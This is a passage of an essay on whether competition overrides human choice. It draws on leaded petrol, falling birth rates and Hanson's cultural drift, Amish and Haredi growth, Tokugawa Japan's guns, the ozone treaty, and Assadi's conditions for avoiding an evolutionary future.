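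But Nordhaus's estimate leaves out pollution and other harms to people who are neither customers nor workers, which economists call externalities. Suppose one paper mill treats its waste at a cost of $1 per tonne of paper, while another dumps its waste in a river, which costs people downstream $3 per tonne. The second mill can charge $1 less and take the first one's customers, even if the managers of both mills care equally about the river. The harm to people downstream doesn't affect which mill wins, just as the harm to islanders facing raiders in better canoes doesn't affect which canoe design wins.

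A tax of $3 per tonne on dumping would give the cleaner mill a $2 advantage. Competition, which had favoured dumping, would then favour treatment, even though the tax would not make anyone more virtuous. Applying the tax requires someone to measure the harm and a government willing to act, and both can take a long time.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a small amount of tetraethyl lead to petrol could stop engines from knocking. Knocking, in which part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment, wastes power and can damage the engine. Ethanol also worked, but it took much more of it, and General Motors could not control it through a patent. The company and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell the lead additive. It gave refiners a cheap way to improve their fuel and motorists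 better engines, and Ethyl's owners profited from both.

People already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and dozens fell ill, some with hallucinations. The Ethyl company suspended sales of its lead additive for petrol the next spring while a government committee investigated. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, though it had studied only about 250 men and called for further research. Sales resumed, and Robert Kehoe, whose work the industry funded, was the leading researcher on the subject for decades. By 1936 about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

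A refiner could sell unleaded petrol and stay in business, as the American Oil Company did for decades with its premium grade. But few drivers had reason to pay more for it, because each driver's exhaust mostly affected other people. Refiners that used lead could therefore keep nearly all the customers, and the children who breathed the fumes had no influence on sales.

The harm became easier to measure once people began to remove the lead. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by about half and average blood lead fell by 37%. By 1988–1991, average blood lead had fallen by 78%, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre, though manufacturers had also removed lead from food cans. Lead damages children's developing brains. Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that exposure linked to petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824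 million points, or about 2.6 points each. The exact total is uncertain because it is extrapolated from smaller studies.

American law first weakened the incentive to use leaded gasoline by regulating other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict limits on exhaust gases, and car makers met them with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so General Motors, which had sold its share of the lead additive maker Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded fuel for its cars. The Environmental Protection Agency also limited lead itself in 1973. Ethyl challenged those limits in court and lost in 1976.

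The agency later let refineries trade the right to use lead, so those that could remove it cheaply could profit from removing it. In 1985 and 1986 the agency cut the permitted amount by more than 90%. It estimated that the benefits would be over ten times the cost, counting the effects on adults' blood pressure, implying that lead had been costing the public more than ten dollars for each dollar it saved refiners.

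The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Companies kept selling the lead additive abroad, and in 2010 one of them, Innospec, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq so that they would keep buying it. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021, 98 years after the fuel was first sold in Ohio.

This history supports only part of the claim that competition overrides choice. Particular people chose, promoted and defended lead, so its spread was not blind selection. Competition then made it hard for any one refiner to give up lead, until governments changed the rules for all of them. But nearly 50 years passed between the deaths in New Jersey and the first federal limits. Lead was also a fairly easy problem to solve, because refiners had affordable substitutes and car makers eventually had their own reason to want it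 gone.

### Corporations as impersonal agents

In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that long before people built AI, they gave much of their power to other artificial agents: states and corporations. These can own property, make binding promises, outlive all their members and reach decisions that none of their members would have made alone. On this view, a corporation can pursue profit in ways that many of its staff dislike, and keep doing so after they have all left.

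One reply is that corporations have these powers only because the law grants them. Britain let companies incorporate by simple registration in 1844 and gave shareholders limited liability in 1855, so they could lose no more than they had invested. Governments can also dissolve corporations or break them up, as the US Supreme Court did in 1911 when it ordered Standard Oil to split into 34 companies. So people can still control corporations, even though corporations are impersonal in Runciman's sense.

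But corporations can influence the governments that make these laws, and governments also compete with one another. New Jersey attracted many large companies in the 1890s by placing unusually few restrictions on them. When Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened its laws in 1913, companies began to register in Delaware instead, and New Jersey later repealed most of the changes. Well over half of America's 500 largest companies are now registered in Delaware. After Tesla and several other companies left, Delaware changed its law in 2025 to give controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits.

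States can compete for company registrations because a company can register in one state and do business in all of them. The federal limits on lead, however, applied to petrol sold anywhere in the country, so a refiner could not avoid them by moving its registration to Delaware.

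## Falling birth rates: whether modern culture has escaped selection

Early farmers spread largely because they had more children than foragers. People in rich countries today could feed far more children than those farmers could, yet most have two or fewer. Low fertility therefore looks like a case of human preference overriding selection.

The usual measure of fertility is the number of children a woman would have if she gave birth at the current rate for each age. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. In 2024 the rate was about 1.6 in the United States, 1.2 in Italy and 1.15 in Japan. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023 and has since recovered to about 0.8. At 0.8, every 100 South Koreans would have about 40 children and 16 grandchildren.

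Birth rates are falling in poorer countries too. The journalist Camilla Cavendish, whom Mounk interviewed in *Camilla Cavendish on Why Falling Birth Rates Aren't a Feminist Success Story*, says the Indian state of Tamil Nadu now has a lower birth rate than most of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, reports that the decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. He and Patrick Norrick attribute it to modernity, which they argue makes it easy to have no children and more expensive to have a third.

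### The dream time

Robin Hanson, who thinks selection explains most of history's trends, has made two arguments about why this freedom may not last. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he argues that wealth now protects people from the results of behaviour that selection would otherwise remove. Acting on a false belief that might starve a poor farmer costs a rich person only some money. Hanson counts small families among these behaviours, because people have far fewer children than they could afford.

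Hanson expects the protection to end because income cannot outgrow population forever. If total income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10 to the power 3,000 in a million years, but the galaxy has only about 10 to the power 70 atoms. Some groups still have large families, and Hanson argues that unless strong central controls prevent it, these groups will eventually grow faster than the economy and bring income per person down to near subsistence. He expects that people will still be basically happy.

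The calculation shows that economic growth must eventually stop, but a million years would give people plenty of time to agree on limits to population. Hanson's forecast therefore depends on his doubt that such limits would arise and last.

### Cultural drift

In *dreamtime drift*, Hanson says that in 2009 he saw that cultures had become less varied and selection had weakened, but missed that cultures were also changing faster from within. His later work treats these changes together as a breakdown of cultural evolution.

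According to *Our Big Oops*, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures three centuries ago. They changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease, and neighbours soon replaced any culture that picked up harmful habits. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single dominant culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now hardly ever die. The world economy once took about a thousand years to double and now takes about 20, so even a norm that worked well can quickly become outdated.

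Hanson worries about norms that people can't easily change alone, such as when to marry or how much attention parents owe each child. He does not worry about technology or business methods, because a firm can try a new method alone and soon see the results. He calls a norm maladaptive if groups that hold it tend to leave fewer successors. Falling fertility is his clearest example, and he is less sure about others, such as rising drug addiction and overspending on medicine.

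Conquest now rarely eliminates states, which fits the claim that selection among cultures has weakened. The claim that selection used to correct bad norms quickly is harder to believe, because estimates by Soltis and colleagues for New Guinea imply that even a helpful custom takes centuries to spread. Hanson's estimate of the slowdown in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* is also poorly supported, because he got it by asking five AI language models how much faster a healthy cultural evolution would correct the habits that lower fertility. He took a middle answer of about 5.5 times.

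The fall in fertility may not require drift. In the same post, Hanson lists ways in which old habits could lead to fewer children under new conditions. People still want sex and status, but contraception now separates sex from children, and the pursuit of status keeps people in education longer. Pensions also replace the support that children once gave their parents in old age. These explanations resemble Fernández-Villaverde's, and they account for fertility falling in so many countries at once. If norms were drifting at random, we would expect fertility to rise in some places. Hanson can reply that elites copy one another, or that people everywhere are returning to habits older than farming.

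Hanson revised the argument in *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* (September 2026). He says that less variety, weaker selection and faster-changing conditions do not seem enough to explain how fast culture has decayed. He now mainly blames elites in fields such as art, philosophy and politics, who embraced innovation because science and business had gained prestige from it. He argues that an engineer soon learns whether a new machine works, but the effects of a new moral norm on a whole culture may take centuries to appear.

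A commenter on the post replied that people have often noticed the harm much sooner. For example, European families gave up wet nursing, and governments banned factory work for children. If so, people can correct some norms through observation and argument, without waiting for selection to remove the groups that hold them.

Hanson softened his claim further in *Cultural Scope*, published later that autumn. He argues that the few very large cultures that now dominate fix fewer aspects of life than peasant cultures did, because firms and individuals can vary so much for themselves. He concludes that this probably makes drift in these large cultures less severe.

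### How long a minority would take

Hanson expects groups that keep having large families to replace today's main culture. If such a group starts as one person in a thousand and doubles every 20 years while the majority stays the same size, it will be only about 3% of the population after a century but will equal the majority after about 200 years. A group like this would be easy to overlook for the first century, so the small families that are normal today may not stay normal.

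Suppose that a fifth of each generation leaves the group, and that a generation lasts 20 years. The group then grows by a factor of 1.6 per generation instead of 2 and takes almost 300 years to equal the majority. If those who leave join the majority and have just enough children to replace themselves, the majority grows too, and the group takes about 340 years to equal it. The group would stop growing only if at least half of each generation left.

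The Amish, a North American Christian group known for travelling by horse and buggy, come close to the first of these patterns. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their population at 421,200 in June 2026. It reports that families have five or more children on average, that at least 85% of children join the church as young adults, and that the population doubles about every 20 years. Two years earlier, the college's Steven Nolt gave WYSO (2024) slightly higher figures of six to seven children and nearly 90%. *How Do I Count Thee?* calculated doubling times for other parts of Amish society, such as households and congregations, and most were within a few years of 20. These growth rates already account for people who leave.

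Amish growth may be slowing, however. The Amish population has risen by 32% since 2017, which implies a doubling time of about 22 years. The latest year's increase implies about 28 years, though estimates for a single year are less reliable. If the United States stayed at 340 million people, the Amish would match it in about 195 years if they doubled every 20 years, or in about 270 years if they doubled every 28.

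The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, have been growing even faster in Israel. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, put their number at about 750,000 in 2009 and 1,335,000 in 2023, which implies a doubling time of about 17 years. They make up about 14% of Israel's population, so they need far fewer doublings than the Amish to become a majority. However, other Israelis also have many children by the standards of rich countries. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, 94% of Israeli Jews who grew up Haredi still described themselves that way, but some other estimates of retention are lower. Haredi fertility has also fallen, from about 7.5 children per woman in the early 2000s to about 6.5 around 2020.

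### Why inherited fertility may not be enough

Collins and Page (2018) argue in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* that large families will become more common because children tend to resemble their parents in how many children they have. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson describes a projection in which people inherit about 30% of their parents' difference from average fertility. In that projection, world fertility starts rising again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without inheritance.

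Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that inheritance doesn't guarantee this. Their model counts only women and divides them into a high-fertility and a low-fertility type. Let F be the average number of daughters a high-fertility woman has, and p the probability that each daughter is also high-fertility. If daughters of low-fertility women never switch, the number of high-fertility women shrinks whenever

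p × F < 1

Having more than one daughter each is therefore not enough. High-fertility women must have more than one daughter each who also becomes high-fertility.

Selection can make high fertility the norm without making the population grow, even when daughters switch between high and low fertility in both directions. In one of the paper's examples, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and low-fertility women have 0.33. Daughters of high-fertility women have an 80% chance of taking after their mothers, and daughters of low-fertility women have a 25% chance of becoming high-fertility. High-fertility women eventually make up about three-quarters of the population, but the population still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

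The Amish are far above this threshold. A woman with five children has about 2.5 daughters, and with 85% retention, about 2.1 of them stay Amish. The Amish would stop growing only if fertility fell below about 2.4 children at that retention rate, or if retention fell below 40% with five children per woman.

Arenberg and colleagues also doubt that high-fertility groups will keep having so many children. They examined surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which have about 60% of the world's births. In all but two, women born more recently had fewer children by age 30. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town or the countryside, and fertility fell in every group. In the United States, completed fertility fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, both among women who attended religious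 services and among those who didn't.

This is good evidence that large families are becoming less common almost everywhere. It is weaker evidence about small, closed communities, because a group like the Amish would hardly affect the averages for such large categories. Arenberg and colleagues accept that groups that have enough children and retain enough of them may still arise.

The economist Tom Vogl finds that the link between parents' and children's fertility strengthens as a country's fertility nears replacement level, which pushes average fertility back up. But Arenberg and colleagues cite his research as showing that any such effect has been small in the past. In Price's equation, selection raises the average desired family size because people from large families make up more of the next generation. Transmission lowers it when people want fewer children than their parents did. So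 far the effect of transmission has usually been much larger. French fertility began to fall in the late eighteenth century, and about eight generations of selection have not reversed the decline.

### Norms that spread, and minorities that change

Norms can spread between groups much faster than any group can multiply. Iranian women had about 6.5 children each in the early 1980s and about two by the early 2000s. In the same 20 years, a minority growing as fast as the Amish would have doubled once.

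In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (October 2026), Hanson compares the Amish and Haredim to early Christians, who he says took over the Roman Empire by doubling every 20 years for three centuries. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated a similar growth rate but attributed much of it to conversion, whereas the Amish grow almost entirely from within, according to Elizabethtown College. Christianity's success is therefore mostly an example of ideas spreading between groups. The same process could lead the Amish to have smaller families or other people to have larger ones.

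The Amish resist outside norms partly by keeping their distance, which may become harder as they grow. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* describes a study of speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the language most Amish people use at home. Families who lived on farms without phones showed no sign of limiting births, but the study found modest evidence that speakers in general might be limiting them from their late thirties. If farmland becomes too expensive, more families will have to work elsewhere and may choose to have fewer children. But the share of Amish people who stay in the community has risen over the past century, even as many of them left farming.

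In 2009 Hanson named three groups that were growing unusually fast, the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons. Hutterites, who farm communally on the North American plains, had about ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century but about half as many by the end of the century. In Utah, where Mormons are the largest religious group, fertility is now about 1.8 children per woman.

A minority's relationship with the majority also changes as it grows. Israel exempted about 400 religious students from military service in 1948, when this made little difference to the army. By 2024 the exemption covered tens of thousands of men, and the Supreme Court ruled that it had no legal basis and that the government had to draft them. Hanson recognises that such groups depend on the majority's tolerance in *Four Culture Fixes*, where he says human extinction is unlikely if today's declining civilisation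 keeps tolerating groups that break its norms.

### Maladaptive for whom

Calling low fertility maladaptive means that the people who choose it, or their norms, will leave fewer successors, not that those people live worse lives. A couple may have one child because they wanted only one, and contraception has spared many women pregnancies they did not want.

Hanson replies in *Our Big Oops* that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to persist. But many people mainly want things they can have in their own lifetimes, and ideas can outlast their authors without being passed down to the authors' children.

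Conditions that help a culture persist can be terrible for the people in it. Hanson says reviving poverty, war and disease might restore selection, though it would do severe harm. In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, from late October 2026, he suggests that directing cultural evolution deliberately might be better than reviving the blind kind. He proposes, for example, using betting markets to forecast how much influence a group will have in a century or two, and rewarding its leaders when the forecast improves. This would give people more control over cultural evolution, but it would still reward leaders for their group's lasting influence rather than its happiness or freedom.

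Low fertility can still harm people. Cavendish argues that intensive parenting and the difficulty of finding a partner keep people from having the children they want, so low birth rates don't simply reflect preference. Ageing societies also have fewer workers to support each retired person. Hanson predicts that innovation will almost stop once the world's population starts to fall, which he expects in about 30 years.

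Hanson also warns that if insular religious groups replace today's main culture, the world could lose democracy, gender equality and open inquiry, at least for a while. The groups' descendants might not miss these things, but people who value them now would have reason to regret the loss. In *Four Culture Fixes*, he suggests founding new high-fertility communities that keep more of what people value today, though he admits that only a tiny fraction of cults become fertile, insular and durable.

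## Holding back a competitive technology: guns in Japan and the ozone treaty

A ruler who gives up a weapon, or a manufacturer who gives up a cheap chemical, may lose to rivals who keep using it, whereas a couple can decide to have one child whatever their neighbours do. People who think societies can still refuse such technologies often cite Japan, which supposedly gave up guns for more than two centuries, and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty restricting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

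### Whether Japan gave up the gun

In 1543 Portuguese traders sheltering from a storm showed their matchlock muskets to the lord of Tanegashima, an island off southern Japan. He bought two and ordered a local swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry. Japan's lords were at war with one another, and guns spread quickly through their armies. By the 1590s gunners made up about 30% of Japanese forces. Tokugawa Ieyasu then defeated his rivals, and his family ruled as shoguns from 1603 until the 1860s.

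Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the next part of the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to Kirkus Reviews' summary, Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese gave up guns for over 200 years. In Perrin's account, guns threatened the warriors' power and took the skill and beauty out of combat, so the shoguns choked off their manufacture. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation quotes, he called Japan's example a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons. He also thought it proved that an economy could be prosperous and civilised without growing. Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, found the story well told but could not see how it proved the claim about growth.

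Japan's rulers restricted guns. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled before the Tokugawa shoguns, ordered villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. From 1607 the shoguns put the gunsmiths of Nagahama, one of the main gunmaking centres, under official control. These smiths needed permission from the capital to fill an order, and later received a stipend even when they made nothing, so that they would not sell guns secretly. In Sakai, another centre, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to at most about 500 a year by 1700.

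But a gun can last for generations, so falling production doesn't show that people gave up the guns they had. By one estimate, 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation under the Tokugawa. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) brings together the work of Japanese historians, who have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s because the archives contradict it. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell 2009) is one of the few works in English to correct his account.

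Many of the guns belonged to villagers, who used them to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. In part of the Kumamoto domain, one of the territories that lords governed under the shogun, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The 955 households of the Shiiba mountain villages had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. After a great peasant uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

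Enomoto argues that officials cared less about who kept a gun at home than about who wore a sword in public, which set warriors apart from everyone else. The Japanese mostly gave up using guns against one another. An order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that took up guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water, and villages could take such disputes to court instead. When villagers rose against a lord over taxes, they fired guns as signals but rarely at people. Lords seldom fired on them either, partly because they could lose their legitimacy by doing so. Villages also decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish.

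### Restraint without rivals

Perrin's story is still partly right despite these corrections. The Japanese kept their guns but largely stopped improving them, and many of their soldiers still carried matchlocks in the 1850s, long after European armies had replaced theirs.

This did them little harm because they had almost nobody to fight. The Tokugawa took their last enemies' castle at Osaka in 1615, and after the uprising of 1637–38 Japan had no serious civil war for over two centuries. The shoguns made each lord spend much of his time in the capital with an expensive retinue and leave his wife and heir there as hostages. A lord could safely neglect his guns as long as his neighbours could not attack him.

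The sea helped to shield Japan from foreign rivals. Japan had failed to conquer Korea in the 1590s and did not try again, no neighbour invaded Japan, and the European powers were months away by ship. From the 1630s the shoguns also limited foreign trade to a few partners, which made it harder for a lord to buy weapons abroad. Better guns would have brought little advantage in these conditions. Because the shoguns had ended the competition, the Japanese were hardly refusing something that competition favoured.

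In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near the capital with four warships, two of them steam-powered, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate signed a treaty the next year. Several domains bought modern rifles and cannon from foreign merchants, and an alliance of domains overthrew the shogunate in 1868. The new government introduced conscription in 1873. Japan had returned to military competition within 20 years of Perry's arrival, as one would expect from Dafoe's argument about technological determinism.

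Most Japanese probably gained from the long peace, though they had no say in whether the shoguns ruled them. The peace depended more on one family's control of all the lords than on any shortage of guns. Japan is therefore a poor model for nuclear disarmament, because the states that own nuclear weapons have no common ruler and can strike one another within an hour.

### How the ozone treaty changed the incentives

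Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, now called the ozone hole. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

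CFCs are like the waste from the paper mill that dumps in the river, because most of the harm from one country's emissions falls on other countries. But the harm from CFCs was so large that some countries had reason to act alone. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's cuts would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them about $3.6 trillion in long-run benefits. If the United States made the cuts and nobody else did, Americans would still gain about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. The exact figures are doubtful because most of this was the value of avoiding deaths from skin cancer, often decades later, but the benefits would exceed the cost even if the estimates were far off.

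The leading producers also had less to lose than it seemed. DuPont, the largest, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs. It had opposed regulation for years, but once American limits looked likely, it preferred a treaty that bound its foreign competitors too. It also expected to sell substitutes at higher prices. Competition began to favour companies that could replace CFCs.

A country might still have stayed out and attracted the factories that others were closing. The treaty discouraged this by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them, then stop selling CFCs to them, and later stop importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country would save $10 million a year by staying out but lose $1 million of trade for each large partner that joined. It would be better off staying out if five partners had joined, but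 better off joining if 15 had. The treaty also took effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so the first to sign did not risk bearing the costs alone.

Using trade measures to recruit poor countries would have been harsh, because they had done little to cause the problem and were just beginning to buy refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten more years to make the cuts. In 1990 governments added a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both pressed for such help. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. Members tightened the treaty as substitutes improved, and rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

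### What the treaty achieved

The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* describes the Montreal Protocol as one of the rare treaties that every country has ratified. The organisation also says that countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). Emissions have fallen by less, because old foam and equipment still leak. Scientists estimate from air measurements that emissions of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, fell from more than 300,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 45,000 in 2020.

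The same measurements exposed cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Another team used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers were using the chemical illegally. China's government acted against them, and by 2019 global emissions were back to roughly their earlier level.

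The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. According to WMO, the excess of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has shrunk by about a third since its peak around 2000. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if policies stayed the same. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

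The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery, because it also depends on the weather. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. Unusually strong polar winds enlarged it to 10.5 million square miles. A NASA scientist estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 level. Researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

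The treaty shows that nearly 200 governments can give up a profitable technology without a world government to force them. But few problems are as easy to solve. Few companies made CFCs, substitutes existed or were close, and a country that gave them up lost no military power. Anyone with the right instruments could detect large-scale cheating from abroad. Fossil fuels lack most of these advantages, since they supply most of the world's energy and many governments depend on selling them.

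Even so, many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to an amendment to cut these too. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified it, and WMO expects it to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### Fishing by rotation at Alanya

Small groups can sometimes limit competition without trade penalties or a fund. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described a fishery at Alanya, on the Turkish coast. Around 1970 its roughly 100 fishers were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. After years of trial and error, they agreed on a list of spots far enough apart that one boat's nets would not block fish from reaching another's. They drew lots for the spots at the start of the season, and each day every boat moved to the next spot.

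Suppose there are 30 boats and 30 spots. Over 30 days each boat fishes every spot once, so nobody is permanently stuck with a bad one. Cheating is also hard to hide, because a fisher who takes a good spot out of turn will be there when its rightful user arrives that morning. The rightful user has every reason to object, and the other boats will probably back him up, so the fishers can enforce the rule themselves with almost no effort.

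The state played some part, since Turkish law let local cooperatives make such arrangements, and the fishers left a copy of their list with the mayor and the police. Ostrom classed the scheme as fragile. It assigned fishing spots but did not limit the total catch. The fishers also met every day and wanted much the same thing, which is rarely true of rival states.

### Three ways to stop competition from deciding

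Assadi uses Alanya and the campaign against CFCs as examples of coordination without a central authority. He argues that any one of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future, in which competition produces a world almost no one would have chosen.

- A world government could ban practices that win but that people do not want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let many independent powers agree to hold back and enforce the agreement themselves.
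- A strong defensive advantage could let each group live as it liked, because rivals who grew more powerful still could not conquer it.

Tokugawa Japan met the first and last conditions on a small scale. One authority ruled over all the lords, and the sea protected the country. Assadi's example of defence is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by ship. In both places the protection failed when outsiders' ships improved.

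A world government could form voluntarily, if states gradually gave international bodies the power to use force. Existing bodies have nothing like this power. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear energy from a country that seeks nuclear weapons, but cannot make it stop. The other route is conquest, which one country might manage if its economy suddenly grew much faster than the rest. Britain went from about 1% of the world economy to about 15% as it industrialised. A country that made a similar leap from 15% today could end up with nearly all of the world economy. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a world state that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

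### Why rivals fail to agree

Two obstacles to coordination can stop even rational rivals from making a deal that would benefit them all. Assadi takes them from the political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war.

Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100, each would suffer losses worth 10 if they fought, and both think A has a 60% chance of winning. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war.

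Private information can remove this overlap. If A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85%, it expects 75 from a war and will refuse anything less. B still believes the chance is 60% and will offer no more than 70. A could tell B about the weapon, but B knows A would make the same claim if it were bluffing. If A proves the claim by showing the weapon, B may learn how to defeat it.

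Commitment problems can cause a war even when neither side has a secret. Suppose A peacefully accepts 60% of the territory, and the extra land raises its chance of winning a later war to 75%. B would then expect only 15 from fighting, so A could demand all but 15. If B foresees this, it may prefer to fight now, when it expects 30. A might sincerely promise to ask for nothing more, but no court can enforce that promise.

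Assadi discusses technologies that might help. Zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical methods for proving a statement true without revealing anything else, might let a state show its strength without exposing its secrets. Better lie detectors could show how determined a leader is. To commit to a treaty, states could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke it, or jointly build robots to enforce it.

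These ideas depend on a device or an institution that both sides can trust. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software to check nuclear warheads before dismantling and tried to hide a flaw in it from expert readers. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a state could claim to have dismantled weapons it still had. A deposit has a similar problem, because whoever holds the money must be able to keep it from a powerful state that wants it back.

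The Montreal Protocol avoided most of these problems because governments could measure CFCs in the air without inspecting one another's secrets, and a country that left would immediately lose trade. Agreements to slow AI development might be harder to check.

Deals are also easier if the parties come to want similar things. Assadi suggests that great wealth could make people less willing to risk a fight for more, and that better evidence or moral reflection could bring their values closer together. He does not count on any of this, and some values may make a bargain impossible.

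### A lower bound on an unchosen future

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions, its probability must be at least the probability that all three are missing. Assadi writes this as:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no odds of his own. If the probability at each stage were 50%, the bound would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. This figure assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. If there were a 20% chance that this assumption is false, the bound would fall to 10%.

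To bring the bound below 1%, someone would need to give each condition nearly an 80% chance, or be 99% sure of any one of them. The conditions also affect one another. If states had failed to form a world government because they distrusted each other, coordination would probably fail for the same reason. Raising the chance of that failure from 50% to 80% raises the bound to 20%.

The weak point is the premise that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing. Assadi himself points out that some constitutions and many features of the world's religions have lasted for centuries without an obvious competitive advantage. Competition may be too weak to push the world far in any direction, as it seems to be among many firms. It may also favour things that people want, rather than produce a future that almost no one would have chosen. And governments might control the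 few most harmful practices, as they did with CFCs, without the general ability to coordinate that Assadi has in mind.

Defining the conditions to include anything that stops competition from deciding the future would make the premise true by definition, but it would also make the three probabilities much harder to estimate.

It seems better to treat the premise as uncertain. If there is a 60% chance of an evolutionary future when all three conditions are missing, the 12.5% becomes 7.5%. But such a future could also arise when at least one condition is present. A world government could collapse, or its leaders could fail to foresee where their choices would lead. Assadi told Hear This Idea that choosing the future would mean understanding the effects of present actions millions of years ahead, which may never be possible. If the chance in those cases is 10%, they add 0.875 × 0.1 = 8.75%,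 for a total of about 16%. These odds are illustrative, but they show that doubting the premise doesn't necessarily lower the overall probability below Assadi's bound.

### The case against a single authority

A world government would be one form of what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. It could solve the commitment problem by punishing anyone who broke an agreement. It might also be the only reliable protection if some future technology let small groups kill millions of people.

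The most serious objection is tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could last much longer than earlier ones. Its subjects would have nowhere to flee, and its rulers would see no freer country whose success might make them doubt their system. The state could also let its economy and science stagnate, since no rival would overtake it. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help the rulers, because forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes would threaten them.

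A well-meaning world government could still make mistakes that nobody could correct. In 1948 Soviet authorities suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko, a politically powerful agronomist. Biologists in other countries kept studying genetics, so Soviet scientists could later catch up by learning from them. The shoguns, too, found out how far their guns had fallen behind only because foreigners arrived with better ones. Hanson's worry about decay also applies, since a world government would have no healthier rival to replace it.

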